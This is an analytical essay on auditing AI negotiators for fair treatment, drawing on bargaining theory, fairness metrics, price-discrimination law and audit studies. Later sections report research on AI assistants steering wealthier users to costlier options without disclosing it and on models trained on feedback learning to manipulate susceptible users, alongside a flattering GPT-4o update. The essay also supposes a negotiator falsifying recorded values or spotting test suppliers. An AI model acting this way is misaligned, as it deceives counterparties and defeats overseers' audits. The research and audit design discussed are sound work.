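With B's figures, a seller whose cost is 50 asks for 83.3 and a client that values the goods at 100 offers 83.3, so they only just trade. If the client valued the goods at 99, it would offer 82.7 and the deal would fail, losing a surplus of 49.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that changing the procedure can't fully solve this problem. As Parco and Murphy summarize the result, two-party bargaining with private information cannot in general be perfectly efficient unless an outsider puts in money. In outline, a seller with low costs will admit to them only if honesty earns at least as much as pretending they are high. Likewise, a buyer who values the goods highly must gain at least as much from saying so as from understating their value. When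 it is uncertain whether trade would produce any gain, the rewards needed to keep both sides honest exceed the total gain from trade.

The theorem is about bargaining, and an auditor has powers a bargainer lacks. It can demand invoices and written bids, and a regulator may be able to punish lies. But if an auditor simply asks the parties for their figures, they have the same incentives to misstate them as they had when bargaining, especially if the auditor can order compensation. C would have a reason to inflate the other buyer's offer, and the client would have a reason to claim that the goods were worth less than 100.

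People may shade their figures even when they gain nothing by it. Parco and Murphy ran a version of the sealed-offer game with 40 students, who each played 50 rounds against changing partners. A bonus ensured that a buyer who traded earned its value minus the seller's offer, and a seller earned the buyer's offer minus its cost. A player's own offer affected only whether the trade happened, so offering the true value or cost was the best strategy whatever the other side did. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, players had shaded their offers anyway, possibly because the instructions were confusing. Parco and Murphy rewrote the instructions to explain the best strategy explicitly, and the students still shaded their offers. Firms with proper accounts may behave differently from students in an hour-long session, but an auditor can't assume that promising the parties immunity will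 make their figures accurate.

Private information also weakens a check on the results. Under both rules, a better outside option never lowers a seller's price, so an auditor might be suspicious when a seller had better alternatives than its neighbour but got worse terms. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren) describes how this can happen without trickery. A buyer who doesn't value the goods highly can signal this by responding slowly. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, the buyer has less room to delay, and the signal works less well. Buyers who do value the goods highly then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller is worse off for having the option.

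### Whose estimate counts

Two sides can follow the same rule honestly and still disagree about the price. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a sale in which an AI agent sets the price for the seller and another AI agent decides for the buyer. Each works from its own estimate of what the goods are worth to the buyer. The seller has told its agent to leave the buyer a share η of that value, and the buyer has told its agent to insist on a share σ. If the seller's agent estimates the value at mS and the buyer's agent estimates it at mB, they can trade only if

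(1 − η) mS ≤ (1 − σ) mB.

Suppose the seller's agent offers to leave the buyer 25% of the goods' value, and the buyer's agent requires 25%. The seller's agent thinks the goods are worth 100 and asks for 75. The buyer's agent thinks they are worth 90 and won't pay more than 67.50. There is no deal, although neither agent has lied or been greedy. When the two shares are equal, this happens whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's. Xie points out that proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would not help, because the agents disagree about the value. The paper is purely theoretical, but the condition for failure is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the rest of the model.

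An auditor adds a third estimate of what the goods are worth. Suppose the buyer had accepted 75. An auditor who valued the goods at 80 would conclude that the buyer kept only about 6% of the value and that the seller's agent had broken its promise. An auditor who valued them at 120 would conclude that the buyer kept nearly 38% and that the seller had been generous. In both cases, the agent would have applied the 25% rule correctly to its own estimate.

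The auditor should therefore use the estimates the negotiator held when it made the offer to check whether it followed its rule, and the best available estimate of the true values, whoever made it, to check whether the terms were fair. Xie draws a related distinction between evidence about an agent's estimate and evidence that the agent followed its rule. A benchmark that both sides accept beforehand, such as a published price index, could narrow the disagreement, and Xie's model implies that this sometimes allows a trade that would otherwise fail. But an index gives the going rate for a type of goods, which may be very different from their value to a particular client.

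A highly capable negotiator's own estimates will often be the best available, since it may know the resale market better than the auditor does and a supplier's alternatives better than the supplier does. Using its estimates is sensible but gives it an obvious way to cheat. If it pays B 65 and records that the goods were worth 80 to the client, the midpoint rule gives 65 and the deal looks fair. The auditor may be unable to prove that 80 was wrong for one contract, since honest estimates can also be wrong. Over a thousand contracts the auditor has a better chance, because honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, and the recorded values can be compared with what the client later earned from the goods. This check works poorly for goods that the client uses itself, and it can't test estimates of the supplier's outside option, since nobody observes the sale that the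 supplier didn't make.

### The same outcome from different conduct

Even if the auditor somehow had every figure right, it would know little about how the parties had reached their terms. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared three kinds of bargainer in a trading game and found that groups can produce similar gains in quite different ways.

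Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people to play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for each of the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar, so players could gain by swapping chips they valued little for chips they valued more. Each player proposed three trades, which the others could accept or refuse. The researchers then replayed the same games with language models, and again with purpose-built programs that updated their estimates of the other players' values after every acceptance or refusal. Every group contained only one kind of player.

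In the version with three colours, the human groups achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and the groups of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, achieved 62%. The difference could easily have been due to chance. But people tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and the others often refused. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other copies usually accepted. The purpose-built programs achieved 80% by asking for more than they offered, even though this led to frequent refusals.

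Both language models in the main comparison are from 2024, so their generous style may not be typical of current systems. The study also measured the whole group's gain, whereas the outcome test concerns each party's share, and two groups with the same total could have divided it very differently. The results are therefore a stronger reason not to judge a negotiator by total surplus than not to judge it by shares. Qian and colleagues suggest that models which concede so readily could be exploited by more demanding opponents, but they didn't test such a mixed group, which would be closer to an auditor's problem.

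They could calculate the largest possible gain because they had assigned every player's values themselves. An auditor doesn't know these values, and the negotiator may have changed them before the bargaining began. Suppose the client had first offered C's other buyer a long contract on condition that it bought from nobody else. By the time C signed, it would really have had no alternative, and 75 would be the right price under both rules. To catch this, the auditor would have to use C's outside option as it stood before the negotiator interfered, and decide how far back to look.

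## Comparing the parties: like treatment for like cases

An auditor often can't get the figures the outcome test needs, such as what the goods are worth to the client. Comparing the parties with each other avoids this problem. If two suppliers sold the client the same goods in the same week and one got 15 more, the auditor can ask why without knowing what either should have got.

To run the test, the auditor first chooses the features that make two parties alike, which is most of the difficulty. The auditor then pairs parties that share those features, compares their terms, and asks the client to explain each difference.

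### Which features count

The best-known mathematical version comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They had in mind systems that sort people, such as one that decides which credit card to advertise to each visitor to a website. Their rule needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is 0 if the two are alike for the purpose of the decision and close to 1 if they are very different. The system may use chance, so each person x has a set of probabilities M(x) over the possible outcomes. The system treats people fairly if, for every pair,

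D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. On the simplest measure, two people at distance 0 must have the same chance of seeing each card, and for two people at distance 0.1 these chances can differ by at most 0.1.

*Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (2022) applies the same idea to prices, allowing a larger price gap between two groups of buyers the more the groups differ. An auditor could apply this test to the three sellers. They all supply similar goods at a cost of 50, so the result depends on which other differences the auditor counts.

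| Features that must match | Who is alike | Price gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and cost | A, B and C | 15 between A and the others | Flags A's price against both |
| Also what each believed about other buyers | B and C | 0 | Passes |
| Also what other buyers each really had | A and C | 15 | Flags C's price against A's |

The first choice of features produces a false alarm about A and B, because A's other buyer is a good reason to pay A more. The second misses C. Only the third identifies the right pair, but the auditor can use it only if they already know about C's other buyer. Even then, the client can answer that A knew about its buyer and C didn't. Whether that justifies the different treatment depends on the theory of exploitation and on the negotiator's role, so the comparison identifies the suspicious deal but doesn't establish what was wrong with it.

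Dwork and colleagues don't say how to calculate the distance. They want someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a civil rights organization, to set it, and they want it to be public and open to challenge. They admit that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of three job applicants with different qualifications. It is hard to say whether the first is closer to the second or to the third, and harder to say by how much. The paper concludes that the rule is unsuitable wherever there is no distance that people trust.

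*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel, which could be made up of experts, to score the similarity of a small sample of pairs. A sample can't guarantee that the rule holds for every pair, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee that can be proved. A panel of procurement specialists could probably compare a few dozen suppliers sensibly, but if they saw only the transcripts, they would rate C as similar to B.

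Dwork and colleagues point out, however, that an auditor can use their rule to detect unfairness even when the distance depends on data the system didn't have. So the auditor could match C with A even if the negotiator had no information about C's other buyer. The gap of 15 would then be C's bad luck, since the negotiator could not have used that fact.

A capable negotiator could find a reason for almost any difference in the terms it offers. Suppose there are five parties and ten yes-or-no features, each independent and equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least two parties match on all ten is about 1%. A negotiator that may choose the relevant features afterwards can therefore almost always distinguish each party from the others, leaving the auditor with no like cases to compare.

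Fixing the list of features in advance prevents this, but it doesn't guarantee that matched parties get good terms, because identical treatment always satisfies the rule, even when the terms are bad. If A hadn't known about its other buyer either, the negotiator could have paid all three sellers 75, and no choice of features would have revealed a gap between them.

### When one party would prefer another's deal

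Economists have a version of the test that needs no measure of distance between parties. A set of deals is envy-free if no party prefers another party's deal to its own. Each party judges by its own preferences, so the auditor doesn't have to decide which parties are alike.

B would rather have A's 90 than its own 75, so the test raises a false alarm. C would also rather have A's 90, and the test can't distinguish its complaint from B's. When deals for the same goods differ only in price, every seller wants the highest price, so only a uniform price is envy-free.

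The test works better when the deals have several terms. Take the version of B's deal in which B gets 72 and early payment, which B values at 6. Suppose another supplier, D, has plenty of cash, values early payment at only 1, and gets 75 at the usual date. B values its own deal at 78 and D's at 75, while D values its own deal at 75 and B's at 73. Neither wants to swap, although a comparison of prices alone would show B getting 3 less. Under the test, the price difference counts as accommodation, and in principle the auditor only has to ask B and D which deal they prefer.

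But their answers depend on what they believe. If the negotiator had persuaded a supplier that early payment was worth 6 to it when it was really worth 1, that supplier would be just as content with 72. A persuasive negotiator could therefore remove envy without improving anyone's terms.

### Scripted buyers at car dealerships

Comparisons are much easier to interpret when the auditor supplies the parties. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 trained testers to bargain face to face for 306 cars at 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. Each pair of testers consisted of a white man and either a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. Both bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually within a few days of each other.

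The researchers tried to make the testers alike in everything except race and sex. All were between 28 and 32, had three or four years of education after high school, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. Each tester followed a script. After the dealer's first offer, the tester waited five minutes and offered the researchers' estimate of the dealer's cost for the car. From then on, the tester either split the difference with the dealer each time or raised the offer by a fifth of the gap between it and the sticker price. The testers didn't know the study was about discrimination or that somebody else would visit the same dealership.

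The dealers' final offers to white men would have given the dealers an average profit of $564. Their final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men, and their final offers to Black women were about $410 higher. Offers to white women were $92 higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In 43.5% of the pairs, the dealer's opening offer to the white man was better than the final offer to the other tester.

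Yet the white man got the better final offer in only two-thirds of the pairs, so an auditor could have learned very little from a single pair. If offers vary as much as they did in the study and the two visits in a pair are independent, an auditor would need about 11 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $1,100, and about 670 pairs to have the same chance of detecting a gap of $92.

The audit found gaps, but Ayres and Siegelman conclude that their data do not strongly support any single explanation for them. Dealers may have been prejudiced, and testers reported hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4% of the visits. But the results fitted better with dealers guessing how much each buyer would pay. Dealers opened at the full sticker price with 9% of the white men and 29% of the other testers. In a separate consumer survey that Ayres and Siegelman cite, 61% of Black respondents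 and 31% of white respondents believed that the sticker price was not negotiable. If dealers were acting on such differences, they were using race and sex to guess which buyers were in C's position.

The testers followed a script, so the results show how dealers treated people who behaved alike, but real buyers may bargain differently. An auditor of AI negotiators would want similar control and could get it more cheaply. An auditor with access to the system could send in hundreds of invented suppliers that differ only in whether they know about another buyer. Researchers already test language models with invented personas in much the same way. The results would be of little use if the negotiator could recognize the invented suppliers and treat them better than real ones.

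Large procurement systems also give the auditor similar parties to compare. A chatbot that runs 2,000 negotiations at once probably deals with many suppliers of similar goods, so the auditor can look for patterns across them. By contrast, a negotiation among five governments over a shared river happens once and has only ten possible pairs, and perhaps no two governments are similar enough to compare usefully. If one gets worse terms, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the cause was bad luck, a weak position or exploitation.

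An AI's mistakes also add noise to the comparison. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models act as merchants, making separate sealed bids to 24 customers with hidden preferences and keeping notes on each one. Even the best model earned less than a third of the profit possible in hindsight. With errors that large, a merchant could easily give two similar customers different terms without having any reason to favour either.

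### Equal in what respect

Even with plenty of parties to compare, the auditor must decide what should be equal. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (2022), study a seller that sets a price for each of two groups of customers, and define four ways the groups could be equal. Both groups could pay the same price, or the same share of each group could buy. Customers in each group could gain the same amount on average, counting those who don't buy as gaining nothing. Or the people who don't buy could value the product equally on average in each group, so that neither group misses out on more.

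Cohen and colleagues prove that all four cannot hold at once if the groups value the product differently on average. The proof is short. A group's average valuation is the sum of three parts:

- the share who don't buy, times their average valuation
- the share who buy, times the price
- the average gain per person in the group.

If the groups are equal in all four respects, each of the three parts is the same for both, so their average valuations must be the same too.

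A seller often can't meet even two of the four conditions at once. Suppose one group's valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the other's between 0 and 200. If the price is 60 for both, 40% of the first group and 70% of the second will buy, and the average gain per member is 8 in the first group and 49 in the second. Non-buyers in both groups value the product at 30 on average. To get half of each group to buy, the seller has to charge 50 and 100, which makes the average gains 12.5 and 25. With valuations spread like this, equal prices and equal valuations among non-buyers are the only two conditions that can hold together.

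Equal prices also rule out equal gains for the three sellers. B's outside option is 30 lower than A's or C's, so at any uniform price B gains 30 more over its outside option than they do. If the client still spent 240 in total, equal gains would require prices of 90, 60 and 90 for A, B and C. C would get back the 15 it lost, but all of it would come from B, which had done nothing wrong and had no other buyer.

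A uniform price may also drive some parties out of the deal. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, scaled up by 100, the highest valuation is 100 in one group and 450 in the other, and the product costs 60 to supply. Without a fairness rule, the seller charges the groups 80 and 255. If a rule required it to close more than about a fifth of that gap, it would charge everyone 255, which nobody in the first group would pay. A milder rule would raise total welfare. Their model covers posted prices and assumes the seller knows how valuations are distributed in each group, but a negotiator under the same kind of rule would have a similar incentive to price some parties out.

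Suppose the client's negotiator can make take-it-or-leave-it offers but has to offer every seller the same price. To keep A, the client must pay all three sellers 80, so it gains 20 from each, or 60 in total. If it lets A go and pays B and C 51 each, it gains 98. A then sells to its other buyer, and the surplus of 20 from A's deal with the client is lost. B and C get identical terms, but C ends up 29 worse off than if it had found its other buyer.

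### Who pays for a uniform price

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, estimated who gains and who loses when a company moves from one price to many. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a hiring website whose customers are businesses. It had been charging new customers $99 a month. In a first experiment, they quoted new customers randomly chosen prices. From the responses, they estimated how each kind of customer reacts to price, using details customers gave when they registered, such as their location and the benefits they offered employees.

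In the resulting model, the most profitable uniform price was $327. Personalized prices would raise expected profit by a further 19%. Consumer surplus, the value customers place on the service minus what they pay, would fall by 25%. Even so, 63% of customers would pay less than $327. Most of the loss would fall on the customers willing to pay the most, who tended to be larger firms.

A second experiment partly supported these estimates. ZipRecruiter capped personalized prices at $499 and compared them with a uniform price of $249. Revenue per prospective customer was $41.59 with personalized prices and $37.79 with the uniform price. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.069), but the predictions for both groups were close to the actual results.

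Dubé and Misra note that in their setting, only a uniform price would be envy-free. An auditor who insisted on $327 for everyone would therefore raise the price for most customers, many of them small firms. But the effect of personalized pricing depends heavily on the uniform price it is compared with. With the $499 cap, personalized pricing reduced consumer surplus by only 2% compared with a uniform $327, and raised profit by more than 8%. Compared with the uniform $249 that the company tested, it reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

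Limiting the customer data that the company may use is not a reliable compromise. When Dubé and Misra simulated pricing with some kinds of data excluded, consumer surplus in several cases fell further than it did with all the data. The overall figures also don't show whether anyone was exploited. One firm might have been willing to pay $499 because it urgently needed staff, and another because it didn't know what other hiring sites charged, but the model gives both the same price.

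### How the law compares deals

American law has had a test of this kind since the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936. The Act prohibits a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for goods of like grade and quality where this may harm competition. Once a complainant has shown such a difference, the seller has to justify it, for instance by showing that one buyer was cheaper to supply or that it lowered its price in good faith to meet a competitor's offer.

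The Act protects buyers, so it wouldn't help C, but an auditor could apply the two defences in reverse to judge what a client pays its suppliers. The cost defence would be too strict for the deal in which B accepts 72 and early payment, because it counts only the client's costs and not what early payment is worth to B. Paying early costs the client 2, so the defence would justify only 2 of the 3 taken off the price, even though B prefers this deal to 75.

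The competition defence would justify paying A 80 rather than 75, because A had an offer of 80 to match. It would not justify the remaining 10, which came from splitting the surplus. The result is worse for C, whose other buyer never made an offer because neither had found the other. The client could say that it had no competing offer to match, but that defence would rely partly on C's ignorance.

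The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, brought many cases in the Act's early years but has brought very few in recent decades. In December 2024, it sued Southern Glazer's, a wine and spirits distributor, for allegedly charging small shops more than large chains. This was its first such case in more than twenty years. It also sued PepsiCo in January 2025 but dropped that case in May, while the case against Southern Glazer's continued.

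Patent law has a comparison test too. Companies that own patents essential to a technical standard, such as 4G, commonly promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court rejected Huawei's argument that this promise entitled it to the lower rate that Unwired Planet had given Samsung. The court held that the owner must make a fair rate, based on the value of the patents, available to every licensee, but may give some of them a better one. The standards body had considered and rejected a rule requiring owners to give everyone their most favourable terms.

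On this approach, C could not claim 90 merely because A got it. C would have to show that 75 was below a fair price, which takes the auditor back to the outcome test. The court's practical reason for allowing cheaper licences was that an owner may grant one to attract its first customer or to raise money it needs to survive. A price that one side accepted in desperation is a poor standard for judging everyone else's, so an auditor who compares deals has to check how both the better and the worse one came about.

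## Testing the information used: needs and costs versus mistakes and weakness

An auditor can test which facts about a party affected the negotiated price. Before negotiations begin, the client lists the facts its AI negotiator may use to treat parties differently, such as a supplier's costs or its need for early payment, and those it may not use, such as a supplier's ignorance of the market. The auditor then changes one fact about a party and runs the negotiation again. If the terms change, the auditor checks which list that fact is on.

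This test compares a party with an altered copy of the same party, so the auditor doesn't have to work out a fair share of the surplus or find two similar suppliers.

### Changing one fact at a time

Re-running the negotiation is a good way to check an explanation. If the client says a supplier got a low price because its goods are expensive to collect, the auditor can set the collection cost to zero and run the negotiation again. If the price doesn't change, the explanation is wrong, even if the negotiator's notes are convincing.

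A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor has to run each version repeatedly and compare average prices. Suppose the price for one supplier varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. About 100 runs of each version would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2, and a handful would be enough to detect a difference of 15.

The auditor also can't just replay C's messages in a re-run, because C wrote them believing it had no other buyer and would have written different ones if it had known better. Another language model can stand in for C, but it may bargain worse than C did or fail to use what the auditor has told it. The auditor should therefore use the same stand-in in every re-run and compare the re-runs with each other, not with the original deal.

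Suppose the negotiator always splits evenly the surplus that the other side believes in. Three re-runs would then give these results:

| What the auditor changes | Party's real outside option | Price |
|---|---|---|
| C learns about its other buyer | Stays at 80 | Rises from 75 to 90 |
| B gains another buyer at 80 and knows it | Rises from 50 to 80 | Rises from 75 to 90 |
| The negotiator loses its record of C's other buyer | Stays at 80 | Stays at 75 |

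The first two re-runs produce the same change in price. The client can justify the change for B, since paying more to a seller with a better alternative is accommodation, and it could try the same justification for C. The re-runs show that another buyer affected the price in both cases, but not whether it was allowed to.

The middle column is more helpful than the prices because it shows that the auditor changed B's actual situation but only C's beliefs. An auditor could therefore tell a party what it was missing, leave its actual situation unchanged, and see whether it gets better terms. A party's informed benchmark is the terms it would have obtained had it known the relevant facts that the negotiator knew. A and B are already at their informed benchmarks of 90 and 75, while C is 15 below its own.

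Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant. If B learned that the client valued B's goods at 100 and couldn't get them elsewhere, B might hold out for more than 75. When the negotiator is an ordinary opponent, a workable rule would be to tell the party about its own position, such as what its goods would fetch elsewhere and what the contract will really cost it, but not about the client's position.

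The third re-run is a problem for any test of the information used, because the price stays at 75 and so, strictly speaking, the negotiator didn't use its information about C's other buyer. Anyone who thinks C has a stronger complaint against a negotiator that had this information than against one that didn't is relying on a duty to disclose it or to pay more, and no re-run can establish that duty.

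### Preferences and mistakes

The most principled basis for the two lists comes from behavioural economics. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) separates offers that depend on what customers want from offers that depend on how likely they are to make mistakes. In its example, a monopoly bank charges a fixed fee for an account and a further fee for each dollar overdrawn. Some customers overdraw more than others, because they value the convenience or because they make mistakes such as mistiming a bill payment.

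In the example, every customer values an account without overdrafts at $3. If the bank charges *a* dollars per dollar overdrawn, light users overdraw 2 − *a* dollars and heavy users 4 − *a*. If a quarter of customers are heavy users and the bank must offer everyone the same account, its most profitable fees are about $4.13 for the account and 50 cents per dollar overdrawn, whichever explanation of heavy use is correct.

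Now the bank learns who the heavy users are. If they value overdrafts, it can make overdrafts free for them and charge $11 for the account, which is exactly what the whole package is worth to them. If they overdraw by accident, they won't pay $11, because they don't expect to overdraw so much. The bank can profit from their mistake only through the overdraft fee, so it raises that fee to $2 and charges $3 for the account. The formulas in the paper give these results:

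| | Heavy users value overdrafts | Heavy users overdraw by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy user's gain, same offer for all | $5 | −$1 |
| Heavy user's gain, separate offers | $0 | −$4 |
| Average total gain per customer, same offer for all | $6.375 | $4.875 |
| Average total gain per customer, separate offers | $6.50 | $4.50 |

Being identified costs heavy users $5 if they value overdrafts and $3 if they overdraw by mistake, so pricing based on preferences does no less harm to the people it targets than pricing based on mistakes. But customers who value overdrafts end up no worse off than if they had never opened an account, while those who overdraw by mistake end up $4 worse off. Like the second group, C ended up worse off than if it had made no deal, because it signed one that left it 5 below its real outside option.

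The total gain also rises when the bank prices by preference, because heavy users stop rationing a service that costs the bank nothing, but it falls when the bank prices by mistakes. Competition doesn't prevent this loss. Competing banks would use the profits from mistaken customers to cut the account fee for everyone, so careful customers benefit from being offered the same account as careless ones. If the banks make each group a separate offer, both groups do worse and the banks earn no more than before.

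Pricing by naivety does not always reduce the total gain. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that it never makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off, but its effect on the total depends on whose behaviour the hidden charge distorts. In the bank example, the charge distorts everyone's use of overdrafts. Careful mobile phone customers may cut short useful calls to avoid a charge that careless customers run up. A company that could identify both groups perfectly would drop the charge for careful customers and collect it from careless ones, which would make the total gain as large as possible. A car dealer can offer worthless extras such as rust-proofing to everyone and only naive buyers will accept, so knowing who is naive changes nothing.

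An auditor who looked only for waste would therefore pass the phone company, even though it takes as much as it can from customers who misjudge their own usage. For an audit, the theory's distinction between the two kinds of information is a better guide than its welfare result.

In the bank example, an auditor could also check whether the bank advertises discounts for heavy overdraft use. Customers who knew they would overdraw often would pay a higher fixed fee for cheaper overdrafts, and the bank could profit by offering them that choice, but customers who didn't expect to overdraw would ignore it. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that when usage varies widely and a bank still doesn't advertise such discounts, mistakes are the more likely explanation.

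Something similar can happen in procurement. Suppose the negotiator offers a supplier 4 extra in return for a penalty of 1 for each late delivery. A supplier that correctly expects two late deliveries gains 2. Another supplier also expects two, but the negotiator can see from the supplier's delivery records that there will probably be ten. This supplier accepts because it expects to gain 2, but it loses 6 if ten deliveries are late. If late deliveries cost the client very little, the clause is mainly a way of collecting money from suppliers that overestimate their reliability. The auditor can test for this by rerunning the negotiation with a supplier that has seen its own delivery record.

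The Harvard law professor Oren Bar-Gill draws a similar distinction. In his account, a buyer's willingness to pay depends partly on preferences and partly on misperceptions, and sellers want to charge as close to it as they can. Suppose two buyers look identical to the seller because each would pay up to 100 for a product, but one is too optimistic and would get only 80 of value from it. At a price of 95, the optimistic buyer loses 15 and the other gains 5. C makes the opposite error, setting its reservation price at 50 because it underestimates its real alternative, worth 80, by 30.

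According to Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill thinks it is reasonable to base prices on customers' interest in the product or their ability to pay, because more people can then buy at a price that suits them. He thinks the harm is much larger when one customer pays more than another because of a stronger cognitive bias. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) find that algorithms that tailor prices and products are usually beneficial when customers are well informed and rational, but often harmful when they aren't. They argue that regulators have focused on discrimination by race and sex, and should also look for discrimination based on customers' ignorance and bias.

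They propose, among other things, building a limit into the algorithm on how much worse uninformed or biased customers may do than informed, rational ones. The informed benchmark applies the same idea to one party at a time. In a market with thousands of customers, a regulator could compare groups if it could tell who was informed. With five parties there may be no informed group, and the auditor would have to create one by re-running the negotiation.

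One drawback of the proposal is that a negotiator forbidden to respond to a supplier's misunderstandings might also stop explaining things to the supplier. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), replying to critics of their book *Algorithmic Harm*, discuss both the drawbacks of forbidding personalization and the difficulty of carrying out their own preferred rules. The practical difficulty seems more serious here. A pricing system trained on sales data can learn what people will pay without learning why, so it may have no separate component for misperception that anyone could switch off.

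### Urgency

Urgency can count as both a cost and a weakness. Suppose B has to pay its staff on Friday and will have to borrow at a cost of 10 if it doesn't sell by then. That lowers its reservation price from 50 to 40. If the client would pay up to 100, an even split now sets the price at 70 instead of 75. The negotiator could say that it only took account of B's alternatives, while B could say that the client paid it 5 less because it was desperate.

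Re-running the negotiation without the payroll deadline would raise the price from 70 to 75, but that wouldn't show whether the lower price was fair. The auditor can learn more by asking how far the price should have fallen if B had understood its position and kept a clear head. Under the midpoint rule, the borrowing cost of 10 explains a reduction of 5. If the negotiator paid 55, another 15 needs an explanation. B may have panicked, had no time to look for another buyer, or bargained badly. The 15 is not proof of exploitation, but the auditor can use it to decide what to investigate and to see how much money is at stake.

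However, the result again depends on the choice of rule. Under the outside-option rule, an alternative worse than the ordinary split has no effect on the price. Unless B is also losing money while the talks continue, the borrowing cost therefore justifies no reduction, and a client that paid 70 would have to explain a reduction of 5.

How the negotiator responds to the urgency matters too. Offering B 72 with early payment also depends on B being short of cash, but B values the early payment at 6, so the deal enlarges the surplus and is worth 78 to B, more than the standard 75. Cutting the price to 70 relies on the same need, but moves money from B to the client. If the lists contain only facts, "short of cash" has to go on one or the other. A list of uses could let the negotiator respond by changing the timing of payment, but not by lowering the total value of the offer. This stricter rule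 would keep that value from falling below 75 for B, although it would give the client less reason to deal with suppliers in trouble.

The auditor should also find out what caused the urgency. If B can't pay its staff because the client hasn't paid B's last invoice, the client is profiting from a weakness it created. The fair comparison is with B's position before the client interfered, as with the exclusive contract that removed C's other buyer.

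### What happens when an attribute is blocked

A client might try to avoid all this by keeping sensitive facts from the negotiator. The largest experiment on the effect of doing so studied assistants that disadvantaged the users they worked for. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models access to a user's profile or email and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes by choosing five options from a fixed catalogue of 200. The assistants didn't negotiate, and no seller changed its prices.

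The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who varied in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five traits had two possible values, and the users covered every combination. Every wealthy Alex therefore had a poor counterpart with the same other four traits, the kind of matched comparison an auditor would want from re-runs. The requests themselves contained no clue to the user's wealth.

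When the agents could look up the whole profile, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every type of purchase with enough valid results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. One very small model showed almost no gap, apparently because it often didn't look up the financial information.

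Priyanshu and colleagues then blocked one attribute at a time. When they blocked finances, the flight gap fell to within $17 of zero for every model. Blocking any other attribute usually left most of the gap and sometimes widened it. When they blocked the user's job, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, and Claude Opus 4.8's grew from $284 to $317.

Hiding the financial field may not be enough in practice. The design made finances independent of the other four attributes, so once the agents couldn't see the financial field, nothing else in the profile could reveal who was wealthy, and the gap was bound to shrink. In real life, wealthy people tend to have better-paid jobs and live in more expensive neighbourhoods. Similarly, a negotiator could guess a supplier's cash position from its address, its size and how fast it replies.

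The email trials are more realistic in this respect. Agents that couldn't see the profile but could read the user's ten emails still recommended more expensive flights to the wealthy, though the gap was about a third as large on average. Less access sometimes widened the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's was $248 after it read only two emails, compared with $59 after it read the whole inbox. The researchers suspect that agents allowed to read only a few emails opened the financial ones first, and they recorded Gemini 2.5 Flash doing so in 97% of trials.

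The researchers accept that it is often unclear whether any of this harmed users. Wealthy people may prefer a more comfortable seat, and wealth is one of the factors Bar-Gill would let a seller consider. Harm is clearer when the user asked for the cheapest flight. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, and the models rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides cost. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A numerical limit, such as "under $200", nearly removed the gap for most of the capable models.

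The users were invented and each made a single request, so the dollar amounts may not apply to real purchases. But the comparison between "cheapest" and "under $200" is useful to a client that wants to control a negotiator. A minimum price, or a limit on how far any offer may fall below the informed benchmark, leaves much less to interpretation than an instruction not to take advantage of a supplier's weakness.

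### Learning who is susceptible

An AI system can learn to look for weakness without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to win approval by manipulation. Even when no more than 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety training or using another model to filter the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

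The models and the users were both much simpler than those an auditor would face now, but a later incident with a real product supports part of the result. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. This confirms that training on approval can go wrong at scale, but OpenAI did not report that the model had picked out susceptible users.

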